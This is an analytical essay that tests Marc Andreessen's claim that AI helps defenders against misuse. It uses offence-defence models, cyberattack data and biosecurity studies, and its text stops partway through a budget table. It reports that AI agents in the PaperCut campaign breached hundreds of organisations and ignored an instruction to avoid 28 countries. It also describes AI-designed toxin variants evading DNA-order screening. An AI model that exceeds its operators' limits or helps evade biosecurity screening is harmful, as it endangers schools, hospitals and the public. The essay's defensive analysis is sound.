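# Marc Andreessen's claim that AI is the best defence against people who misuse AI

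## What Andreessen argued, and why the accelerationist case needs it

Marc Andreessen is an American venture capitalist who co-wrote Mosaic, an early web browser that helped make the internet popular. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which managed more than $40 billion by early 2025, according to the Hoover Institution.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, urged companies and governments to build artificial intelligence and spread it through society at full speed. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, described the essay that day as a plea to stop "freaking out". Legislators in the United States and Europe were then weighing rules for AI. Later that month, Andreessen said in an interview that he had stepped in because a "hysterical freakout" had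 reached Washington and Brussels (Fortune, 2023).

Much of the essay deals with five fears about AI. Andreessen rejects four of them: that AI will kill everyone, wreck society with hate speech and misinformation, take all the jobs, and cause ruinous inequality. He accepts the fifth, writing that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things," and names criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. People usually call this misuse, meaning harm that people do on purpose with the help of AI, as opposed to harm from an AI that acts against its users' wishes. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the opening of Andreessen's passage on this fear that month on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023).

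### The argument step by step

In the text on a16z's website, the answer to misuse has four premises.

1. Nobody can contain AI at a bearable price. It is "math and code", and anyone can learn to build it from free courses and published software. Stopping it would take something like "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers".
2. The law already covers the harm. Hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank, making a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act are all crimes. "We don't even need new laws," he writes, and if someone finds a new bad use, legislators can ban that use.
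3. "The same capabilities that make AI dangerous in the hands of bad guys" also make it powerful for the people whose job is to stop them.
4. If everyone who now works towards a ban worked on defence instead, "a world infused with AI will be much safer" than the present one.

The first premise is strongest against a total ban. Andreessen contrasts AI with plutonium, which is rare and hard to get, and by 2023 the knowledge of how to build AI was public. But "math and code" describes only that knowledge, and the most capable models also need a great deal of hardware. Andreessen alludes to this hardware when he imagines black helicopters coming for people's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. A rule well short of a ban, such as requiring a safety test before a company releases its strongest model, would not involve seizing anyone's chips. Andreessen gives no argument against that kind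 of rule in the passage on misuse.

Andreessen first says that laws cover "most" of the bad things people will do with AI, and a few lines later says he knows of no exception. The inconsistency matters less than it seems, because he accepts new bans on particular uses but opposes restricting the technology itself. The harder problem is that prosecution comes after the harm. It can help against a bank thief, but it can do very little about a hostile government, which is on his own list of culprits, or a terrorist who expects to die. Andreessen seems to notice this. He asks whether preventing crimes in advance would mean banning AI, and offers defence as the alternative. So nearly all the prevention depends on defence, even though he puts it second.

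The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise. Read literally, the premise is hard to dispute, because the owner of a piece of software and an attacker can both use a program that finds its flaws. But they may not benefit equally. That depends on the offence–defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or withstand the attack. A tool that both sides have can still shift that balance in either direction. In his marginal notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs agrees that people can use any tool for good or bad ends, but adds that each technology makes some uses easier than others, and that these easier uses can be mostly bad. He asks for "case-by-case thinking".

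Andreessen wants AI used in cyberdefence, in biological defence and in hunting terrorists, but he doesn't work through these cases. The only example he develops is faked media, for which he proposes a system of cryptographic signatures. A publisher uses a secret key to attach a signature, a code that lets anyone check where a video or text came from and whether somebody has altered it. Signatures may be a good remedy, but they are ordinary cryptography and would work the same way without AI. The example therefore supports the general idea that technology can counter threats from technology, which is looser than his claim about AI.

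The fourth premise is a forecast that depends on redirecting people's effort into defence. Andreessen describes these people as safety researchers, ethicists and activists, and moving them all into defence would not obviously protect a hospital's computers or speed up a vaccine. The forecast is also bolder than his case requires. To show that AI does no net harm to security, he needs only defensive gains that cancel the help AI gives to criminals. He promises gains that far exceed that help, says there is "no question" about it, and offers no figures.

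In the plan that ends his essay, Andreessen calls on governments, together with private companies, to "vigorously engage in each area of potential risk" and to use AI to "maximize society's defensive capabilities". He extends this programme to malnutrition, disease and climate. The defence he has in mind is therefore a large public undertaking, and a market left to itself would not meet his own condition. Jacobs asks in the margin who would do the defending, and suspects that Andreessen, a libertarian who wants the state kept away from AI, has no answer beyond public money for people like himself. The plan does give the job to governments and companies, but it leaves open who would pay for it and which agencies would run it.

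### What he did not write

People often shorten Andreessen's argument to the slogan that AI is the best defence against those who misuse it, but his essay does not contain the phrase "best defence". The closest it comes is describing driving AI into the economy as fast as possible as "the best way both to offset the real AI risks" and to keep ahead of China. He proposes two remedies for misuse, first enforcing the law and then using AI for defence. He compares the second with a ban on AI.

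In its original terms, the claim is that law enforcement and AI-assisted defence together are a better response to misuse than prohibition. This is more modest than the slogan and easier to defend, and many people who favour some regulation could agree with it.

His closing plan goes much further. It would let large companies and startups build "as fast and aggressively as they can" and put no regulatory barriers in the way of open source AI. The modest claim supports this plan only if law and defence would leave so little harm that no restriction short of a ban is worth its drawbacks. Andreessen never argues for this. He goes straight from the claim that a ban would be futile and tyrannical to a programme without restrictions on the technology.

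### The work the claim does

Andreessen's essay is one of the best-known statements of the accelerationist case, the argument that people should develop and spread AI as fast as possible because delay would do more harm than the risks. He thinks four of the five fears about AI that he discusses are unfounded, and so give no reason to limit it. But he accepts that the fifth, misuse, is real, so he needs a different argument against limits meant to prevent it.

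If AI helped attackers and did nothing for anyone else's security, every more capable model would bring new victims, and every month of delay would spare some. An accelerationist could still argue that new medicines and economic growth are worth the harm, but he would be conceding that misuse is a reason to slow AI down, and the right amount of restriction would depend on the size of the harms and benefits. Andreessen's claim about defence lets accelerationists avoid this concession. If the remedy for misuse is to give defenders more AI, a law that slows AI also slows the remedy, and somebody who worries about criminals has a reason to want faster progress.

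The accelerationist case needs the claim about defence because only that claim gives a reason to think that hurrying itself protects people. If nobody can contain AI, a ban is pointless, but it doesn't follow that developers should hurry. A government could accept the whole argument about math and code and still ask a developer to hold back a new model for a few months while banks and power companies repaired their systems.

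Rivalry with China is a more serious substitute for the defence claim. Andreessen treats Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest of the real risks, and fear of a rival is a reason to move fast whether or not defenders benefit. But it is a much weaker reason to give the technology away. Open source AI, in his plan, includes what are now usually called open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, including criminals and the Chinese government. The developer cannot recall these models once released. Someone who wants America to win the race and also wants no barriers to open release therefore needs some assurance that the downloads will help the good side at least as much as the bad. Only the claim about defence provides that assurance in the essay.

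### Later versions

Four months later Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a 5,221-word statement of faith in technology and markets. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes its line that AI "can save lives — if we let it", and the phrase "if we let it" also appears in the June essay. The essay tries to show that the danger from misuse is manageable, while the manifesto's line is about patients who go without help when AI comes late. The two fit together, since a reader who believes that people die when AI is delayed will ask for stronger proof before accepting any limit on it. But the lives AI could save through medicine are not evidence of whether attackers or defenders would win.

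Andreessen restated the argument most fully in January 2024, when Cowen interviewed him at an a16z event for Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024). Cowen asked why open source AI mattered for national security, and Andreessen answered with the history of computer security. Companies used to hide their source code so that attackers could not study it. But the flaws stayed in the code, and code is easy to steal; he imagined someone paying the cleaners to plug a USB stick into a machine. Published code has "a lot more eyes" on it, so people find the flaws and fix them. He concluded that "it is really hard to do security without open source".

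That is a sound account of ordinary software, but it applies poorly to AI models. Earlier in the same conversation, Andreessen described a language model as "a giant matrix of numbers". Volunteers cannot read through such a matrix and correct a faulty line as they can with a web server's code. Misuse also differs from the flaws that let attackers into a web server, because someone can use an open-weight model that works properly to break into other systems. Having more people inspect the model would not prevent that, although free access to it might help defenders in other ways.

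Later in the interview he generalised the defensive claim, saying that for every threat from AI "there is a corresponding defense that has to get built". If AI makes cyberattacks easier, there should be AI-based cyberdefences; if armies field autonomous drones, there should be AI defences against drones. The phrase "has to get built" implies that these defences do not exist yet.

He then said a cynic would call this "a classic arms race" and ask whether more threats plus more defences make the world any better. He replied that we need the defences anyway, because missiles and enemy aircraft are a danger with or without AI drones, and networks need protecting from human hackers too. This is a good reason to start building defences, but it doesn't answer the cynic, who wanted to know whether the defender keeps up. Andreessen said defenders had "an opportunity" to keep up and do better, which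 is more cautious than his "no question" of seven months before.

He also restated, more clearly than in the essay, his view that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone, as they do with microchips and databases. A drug designed by AI needs Food and Drug Administration approval like any other drug, and he thinks that is enough.

In the same week Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the same argument in an interview with TIME. (By 2026 he had moved to Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs as executive chairman, according to *Learning Abstractions* by LeCun and Manyika (2026).) Meta was releasing its language models for anyone to download, and the interviewer asked what would happen if AI turned out to favour attack over defence. LeCun first said that the systems of the day were too limited to matter, but that future ones were "a different story".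 With those, he said, developers could either keep the technology secret and hope, or open it up so that progress goes faster and "the bad guys always trail behind". He chose the second option, adding, "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI."

LeCun's version depends on the good side being ahead, with "smarter, good AIs" that take the bad ones down as police and armies do, whereas Andreessen says that both sides have the same capability. Such a lead is hard to reconcile with open release, which gives everyone the same model on the same day. Defenders would have to get their lead from something else, perhaps more computing power or larger numbers. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans already own very powerful weapons. Asked whether that was going well, he said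 guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That may have been true in 2024, but by saying it he conceded that wide access to weapons does harm that the police fail to prevent.

The argument about defence is less prominent in Andreessen's own statements after 2024. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) names bad government policy as the greatest threat to technology startups. By June 2026 Andreessen sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)* (CSIS, 2026), the announcement of a talk he gave at that Washington think tank. His firm's summary of the talk, also titled *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), describes many of the biggest barriers to progress as institutional and lists regulation first.

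One remark from that spring does bear on misuse. Introducing an interview, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) gives his view that utopians and doomers alike are "too optimistic about the pace of change", because eight billion people are messy and slow to adapt. If he is right, his 2023 forecast is harder to believe, because defence in his sense depends on thousands of utilities, hospitals and ministries adopting new tools, while an attacker only has to adopt them himself.

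His colleagues have continued this defensive theme, at least for computer security. In November 2026, Lackey (2026), in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*, called the return of that decade's security emergencies "actually good news". That same month, Andreessen Horowitz proposed an AI-based defence plan for a few hundred operators of American infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators* (2026).

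### Who profits

Andreessen devotes a good deal of his essay to other people's motives, borrowing a distinction from the history of alcohol prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, and bootleggers supported it because they made money from illegal drink. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely believe in the danger, while the Bootleggers want rules that shut out competitors. He counts many critics of AI among the Bootleggers, saying that people who "receive grants to foster AI panic", or a salary from a university or think tank to do so, probably belong there.

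Jacobs turns the charge back on Andreessen. "The more AI succeeds," Jacobs writes, the more "he gets paid", yet the essay never examines its author's motives. Andreessen is open about this interest, and his last paragraph says that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. He has also sat on Meta's board for years, as Masnick and Bode note on the technology blog Techdirt, so he had a stake in LeCun's policy of open release. Even a friendly interviewer, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, explained that he mostly avoids venture capitalists because they find it hard not to "talk one's book", or argue for whatever they have invested in.

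The objection has grown sharper since 2023. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveys 18 of the firm's investments for the Midas Project, a critic of the industry. They include a company that runs fake social media accounts to pass off AI-generated advertisements as real people's posts, and a platform with thousands of models for making deepfakes, 96% of them aimed at identifiable women. Johnston adds that the firm is spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy and helped to launch a $100 million political fund. If this is right, the firm has funded some of the misuse that its co-founder wants defenders to deal with.

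None of this makes the argument false. Andreessen says that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and that arguments deserve an answer on their merits, a rule that protects him and the researchers he calls Bootleggers equally. An author's interest matters most where readers have only his word to go on, and the essay offers only Andreessen's word for its central point, that defenders will come out well ahead. Writing for a16z in *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed*, Ezra and Zhang (2026) say that breaking into systems has become cheap while repairs have not sped up, and they present the gap as "six generational opportunities". A firm that backs AI developers and also looks for security companies to fund can profit from the arms race that Andreessen's cynic described, whether or not anyone ends up safer.

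## Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers in computer security

Andreessen's third premise is that the capabilities that make AI dangerous also help the people who stop criminals. This premise is strongest in computer security, where attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaws in a program. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody break into a system, an exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability to gain access, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability.

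Whether AI helps both sides equally is a question about the offence–defence balance, which can mean the relative cost of attack and defence, the damage that attacks do, or how much each side spends. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews these meanings and concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push the balance towards defence in any case. That is sensible advice for a government, but Andreessen's claim is about which way AI pushes the balance, and testing it requires a measure. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, count the vulnerabilities that an attacker has found and the defender has not.

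### When both sides improve together

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of the search for software vulnerabilities, proportional increases in investment by both sides favour attackers at first and defenders later. They illustrate the effect with a border wall. A wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the invader goes to the gap. While the wall is short, extra spending on both sides mostly means a bigger army coming through the gap. Once the wall is nearly complete, the same extra spending lets the defender close the gap.

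In the software model, the number of openings is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all flaws the defender has missed. In an invented example, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find the same share of them, s. The attacker finds 100·s flaws and the defender has missed a fraction 1 − s of those, so 100·s·(1 − s) are open to attack. That leaves 9 open flaws if both sides find 10%, 25 if both find half, and about 1 if both find 99%. Although the two sides remain equally capable, improving from 10% to half nearly triples the attacker's openings, while improving from half to 99% almost eliminates them.

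The attacker also has to do more work as the defender finds more flaws. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker must find 2 if the defender has found 50 of the 100, 10 if the defender has found 90, and all 100 if the defender has found 99.

In the model so far, a flaw is closed once the defender finds it. In practice somebody has to write a patch, and the patch protects only the systems where it is installed. If owners install only a share p of the patches, the number of open flaws becomes 100·s·(1 − p·s).

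| Share of flaws each side finds | Open flaws if owners install every patch | If they install 90% | If they install half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 10.8 | 50.0 |

In the last column, the number of open flaws never starts to fall. The number peaks where s equals 1/(2p). If owners install half the patches or fewer, that point is at or beyond 100%, so every improvement that both sides share helps the attacker. Equal capability is therefore not enough to support Andreessen's conclusion, because owners must also install the fixes.

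The model understates the defender's advantage in one respect, because it assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Two people who run the same AI model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender, who can close the flaws that both sides know about. This is an argument for giving both sides the same tools. But the model also leaves out things that help the attacker. It assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, and it has only one round, so it cannot represent who finds a flaw first. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. They thought it would favour defence in the long run if the tools found a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

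Timing may matter more than anything else the model omits. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who must get past a series of defences before one of them detects him. The chance of a breach depends so strongly on the relative speed of the two sides that a small gain in the defender's speed can offset an exponential increase in the number of attacks. The paper gives no firm forecast of how AI will change that relative speed. Defenders can slow everything down, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often choose to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

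### The case for defence

History gives some grounds for calm. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, points out that viruses and ransomware have not overrun the internet and no major country has gained a decisive advantage, even though computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Someone in that decade who learned that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM then owned might well have predicted disaster. Tabarrok adds that deaths in war, as a share of population, show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Hackers need good security too, so a technology that makes breaking in easier also exposes them.

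Cullen O'Keefe answered him in February 2024, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*. O'Keefe argues that war deaths do not measure the balance, because strong defences can make a war longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. He also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough for an attacker. He was thinking of an AI that seizes power, but the second point applies to crime too, since a hospital that loses its records this year gains little if the balance recovers five years later.

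Tabarrok's explanation also fits governments better than criminals, because a ransomware gang has few systems of its own to protect. And the internet may look safe partly because people keep what they cannot defend offline. But he is right that anyone who predicts a collapse has to explain why the collapses predicted earlier didn't happen.

Two of those earlier scares were about hacking tools. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a study for Andreessen's firm a16z, recall that in 2003 people feared Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, would arm every amateur. Six years later people worried that Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, would expose every industrial controller. The internet survived both, and defenders began using Metasploit to test their own systems. But Ezra and Zhang think the comparison has a limit, because with Metasploit people still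 had to write the exploits, choose the targets and run the attacks, and AI agents are starting to take over those jobs.

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Richard Socher goes further than Tabarrok and argues in *AI Safety Paradox* that very cheap intelligence will favour defence. He reasons that the number of ways to attack a system is large but finite, so as AI drives the cost of closing off each one towards zero, a defender with a fixed budget can eventually close them all. As a hypothetical example, $1 million would fix 1,000 flaws at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10 each. This is Socher's reply to the common argument that an attacker has to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time.

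Socher's argument describes the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where the defender finds nearly every flaw. He thinks open-source AI makes this outcome more likely, but concedes that the argument fails if attackers can cut their costs massively and defenders cannot. The argument is weak on this point because he assumes that c is mostly the price of intelligence. That is reasonable for finding a flaw and writing a patch, but installing the patch may mean shutting down a hospital system for a night or sending a technician to a substation, and cheaper AI reduces those costs much less.

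Experiments confirm that AI can do the part of the work that Socher has in mind. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in 54 million lines of code. Of the flaws that the organisers had planted, the systems found 77% and patched 61%.

That is impressive, but it still leaves many flaws for an attacker with equally good tools. Out of 100 such flaws, he could exploit 16 if he found exactly the same ones as the defenders, and about 30 if his discoveries were independent of theirs. Both numbers hold only if every patch reaches every system.

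In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set AI agents against each other in 23 matches. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. One agent on each team defended the team's machine while another tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 46 defending agents, 25 patched at least one flaw, while only 13 of the 46 attacking agents got in. But a defender also has to keep its service running. Only 11 defenders patched a flaw and kept everything running, and only 7 did so and also had no intruder. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 13.

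So the defenders lead only if the effect on customers is ignored. The sample is too small to establish that the two sides are equal either, and the model, from May 2025, is well behind the best models of late 2026. The setting also favoured the defenders. Each defending agent had the administrator's password to a single machine and could immediately change anything on it, which very few security departments can do.

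### Patches that arrive late

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that most of the debate about AI and security focuses on the wrong defenders. Google can search its own code with AI and fix what it finds, but most companies are what Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organisations, with old software, few security staff and slow updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

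Large and well-funded companies fail in the same way. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites, announced a critical vulnerability. The credit agency Equifax patched its systems within days but overlooked one old application. Attackers got in through it in May, stayed until the end of July and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax's own auditors had recommended automated patching and a proper inventory of its systems years before, but the company had not acted. An AI that kept track of Equifax's servers might have prevented the breach, but one that was better at finding flaws would not have, because the flaw was already public.

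Many trailing-edge firms have escaped harm because skilled attackers were scarce and chose more lucrative targets. Murphy and Stone predicted in August 2025 that AI would remove this protection by making each additional attack cheap. They say it hardly matters to such firms whether AI favours offence or defence in principle, because AI improves defence only for those who invest in it.

By November 2026 Andreessen's own firm was publishing evidence that attackers were getting faster. Ezra and Zhang use figures from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, for the average time between the public disclosure of a vulnerability and the first attack that uses it. This time fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 days in 2020–21, 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023. By 2024 the first attack came on average a day before disclosure, and in 2025 it came seven days before. They write that patching did not get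 faster over the same period. Their evidence for this is rougher because it combines several kinds of average from different groups of organisations, and they advise treating it as a range.

These numbers do not show that AI caused the change. Ezra and Zhang say that "the lines crossed before agentic AI existed," meaning AI that carries out long tasks by itself. Professional attackers, mostly state groups and ransomware gangs, were already breaking into systems before patches came out. In Ezra and Zhang's view, AI changes how many other people can do the same, and how quickly they can exploit flaws that are already public. Until recently attackers had used only about 6% of published vulnerabilities, perhaps because they had no time for the rest.

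The PaperCut campaign shows what happens when they do have time. PaperCut is software that manages printers in schools and offices. On 31 August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack it through two vulnerabilities disclosed four days earlier, and the agents breached the first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, according to *Agents Gone Wild*, an analysis by GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet. In total, they breached 395 organisations and 440 servers in 48 countries, according to *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026). Half of the organisations were schools. Ezra and Zhang add that the agents ignored an instruction to stay out of 28 countries.

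The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, so all of those schools could have downloaded the same capability. Andreessen's premise held in that sense, but it didn't protect them. A school with a two-week deadline for updates, which is stricter than most British businesses have, could have been complying with its own policy when the agents attacked. The count leaves out organisations that fixed their servers in time, and nobody knows how many of those had help from AI. The campaign therefore shows how quickly an attack can now overtake an ordinary defender, but not how often defenders succeed.

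Ezra and Zhang predict outbreaks like WannaCry rather than a catastrophe. In 2017 that malicious program disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, 59 days after Microsoft had released the patch that would have stopped it. Ezra and Zhang think the damage will be worst where owners cannot update their systems quickly. Microsoft could repair much of the world's software by itself after the attacks of the early 2000s, but the systems exposed in 2026 come from thousands of suppliers, and many no longer receive updates.

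### Defence that is mostly not AI

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

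This is probably the best current evidence against panic, and it supports half of what Andreessen says, namely that defence works even against attackers who have AI. But the defences that work here are largely habits that security staff were recommending long before 2023, such as installing updates promptly, and the British survey suggests that most businesses have not adopted them. These businesses lack money, staff and attention more than they lack capable models.

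The defence plan that a16z published that month supports the same conclusion. Anne Neuberger, a partner at the firm and former White House adviser on cybersecurity, wrote it. She does give AI a substantial role. As EconoTimes summarises the plan, AI would find exposed systems, rank them by importance and write fixes. These include protective settings for industrial equipment that stays in service for more than 20 years and sometimes cannot be updated without risking an outage. Later, AI laboratories and manufacturers would build software replicas of such equipment to test fixes safely.

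Much of Neuberger's other advice would have made sense without AI. Neuberger wants company chiefs to take control systems off the open internet, separate office networks from the networks that run machinery, and prove that essential services can run by hand for 72 hours. Larger operators would also help smaller ones. These measures limit the damage when an attacker gets in, so they work even if the attacker has the better model. But somebody has to pay for them. *Introducing Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation* (Neuberger, 2026) describes schools, hospitals and small cities as the least resourced defenders, and announces a charity to bring them AI tools and hands-on help.

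Her colleagues do not quite agree on whether patching can catch up. Lackey expects companies to install updates far faster than they do now. They used to hold back because an update might break something, but he thinks the speed of AI attacks will make waiting the bigger risk. He admits this is harder than it sounds, because much of the software companies run has no maintainer. In their follow-up article, Ezra and Zhang think the gap "won't close by patching harder" and put their hopes in products that protect systems nobody can patch quickly. Both forecasts come from a firm that invests in such products.

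In October 2026, a16z advised the companies it backs to consider doubling their security spending and delaying new products until they had patched every vulnerability (de la Garza and Lackey, 2026, *Patch or Die*). A technology company backed by a16z may be able to afford that, but a school district probably can't.

A developer can let defenders use a new model before attackers get anything as good, an advantage the Mandiant figures don't reflect. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, calls the present "a defender's window" and says the advantage may be temporary. Staged access is based on the same reasoning. Chosen defenders receive a model first and the public later, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Like LeCun's version of Andreessen's argument, this one depends on defenders having a lead.

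The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up offence. For example, an AI that searches a company's systems for weaknesses could help attackers too. Companies could also face liability for weaknesses they discover in their own systems, which is why Neuberger's plan calls for legal protection. A utility that uses AI to find 1,000 flaws but has the staff to fix only 100 would be left with a list of 900 known flaws that a court could ask about, and an attacker with the same list would need only one of them.

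## Biological attack, terrorism and faked media

Andreessen also wants AI used against biological attack, terrorism and faked media, where defenders depend on much more than software. A software patch, once written, costs almost nothing to copy to a million computers. Installing it takes longer, but doesn't require building a factory first.

### From outbreak to vaccine

A government facing a new disease has to detect the outbreak, then design a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and distribute it. AI shortens some of these steps far more than others. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved only those few days. US regulators authorised the vaccine that December, and most American adults waited until the following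 spring for a dose.

COVID was a favourable case for vaccine design because researchers had already studied related viruses for years. Where nobody knows how to make a vaccine, as with HIV, design can take decades, and AI could save much more time than it could have for COVID. AI may also speed up detection by spotting unusual patterns in hospital records or sewage samples, though people still have to collect the samples. It can help researchers discard weak candidates before a trial, but it cannot speed up a volunteer's immune response. Manufacture and distribution depend mostly on factories, refrigerated lorries, nurses and people's willingness to be vaccinated.

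Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cited this slowness in July 2026 to dispute the claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The claim appeared in a letter supporting open-weight models, which many technology companies had signed. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei called the opposite at least as likely. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example of such a task is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to accelerate COVID vaccines.

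"Multi-year" is a slight exaggeration for the United States, where vaccines became widely available about 15 months after scientists published the sequence, but it is fair for much of the world. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since his company sells closed models that compete with open ones.

A better reason for doubt is that attackers have to do physical work too. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, its own laboratories and a trained virologist, but as far as anyone knows its biological attacks killed nobody. More recently, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks like those involved in producing viruses. Of those who could use AI models with the safety filters off, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

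That trial used models from 2025, and so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a real effect. Other results are more worrying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for the work of acquiring a bioweapon. It also reports that an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but describes the overall evidence of real-world help as mixed.

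Bengio and colleagues cite only one study of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, by Aveggio and colleagues at the think tank RAND in 2025. It suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One study is thin evidence, but there is a good reason to expect the same result. If AI speeds up the thinking equally on both sides, the attacker has only one laboratory's work left to do, can fail in private any number of times, and needs to succeed only once. The defender still has to run trials, fill millions of vials and reach a whole population. Andreessen's third premise, that both sides gain the same capability, can therefore be true while the defender falls further behind.

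Some defences avoid this race because people can put them in place before an attack. Bengio and colleagues mention reducing the spread of disease indoors, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and stockpiling medical supplies. AI can help develop the drugs, but improving ventilation in places such as schools is mainly construction work.

Andreessen made a similar point about COVID when he spoke to Stratechery a few weeks after publishing his essay. He said that "all that mattered was basically airflow", and that even a leading hospital may have only one or two rooms designed to contain an airborne virus. He recalled New York running out of protective gear and asking people to donate rain ponchos to hospitals. He also complained that policy didn't change once the science was clear. The failures he described were in manufacturing and government, and better AI would not necessarily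 have fixed them.

Andreessen and the podcaster Sam Harris debated "dangerous information", among other subjects, in *Debating the Future of AI* (2023). But in his essay, Andreessen discusses biological weapons only briefly and doesn't address how long defence takes.

### A gap that AI found and helped to close

The best example in Andreessen's favour comes from the stage before anyone has a weapon. Companies that make DNA to order check orders against known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to produce altered versions of the genetic code for the toxin ricin, and sent them to four of these companies. Nearly all passed the checks, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

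In a larger study published later in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report that thousands of AI-made variants got past the screening software. Slight changes could be enough to evade it, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The researchers then worked with the industry to update the software. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the study, the updates greatly improved detection and can flag dangerous proteins even after AI has altered their sequences.

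This strongly supports the third premise, because the capability that exposed the gap also helped defenders close it. But the fix was a software update, so it avoided the slow steps that a vaccine has to go through. The update also screens only orders sent to companies that use it, and an attacker who can try many variants needs just one that still passes.

Secrecy also helped. In 2023 the researchers showed their paper to Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, who told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. They published two years later, when the updates were already in use. The defenders had a lead because the researchers held back what they knew. This is closer to staged access than to the open release Andreessen favours.

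The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the result "deeply worried" him. He considers it about as close as unclassified research can get to proving that AI can design sequences that get past the best screening software. Many tools for designing biological molecules are open to everyone, and Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Screening companies will probably have to keep updating their software as these tools improve.

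### Who pays for biological defence

Andreessen's fourth premise depends on a large defensive effort, much of it by governments. American budgets show how much of it they are doing.

The main agency is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department. Its spending plan, ASPR (2026), contains these figures for 2025 and 2026, and ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* gives the White House's request for the first two programmes in 2027.

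| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
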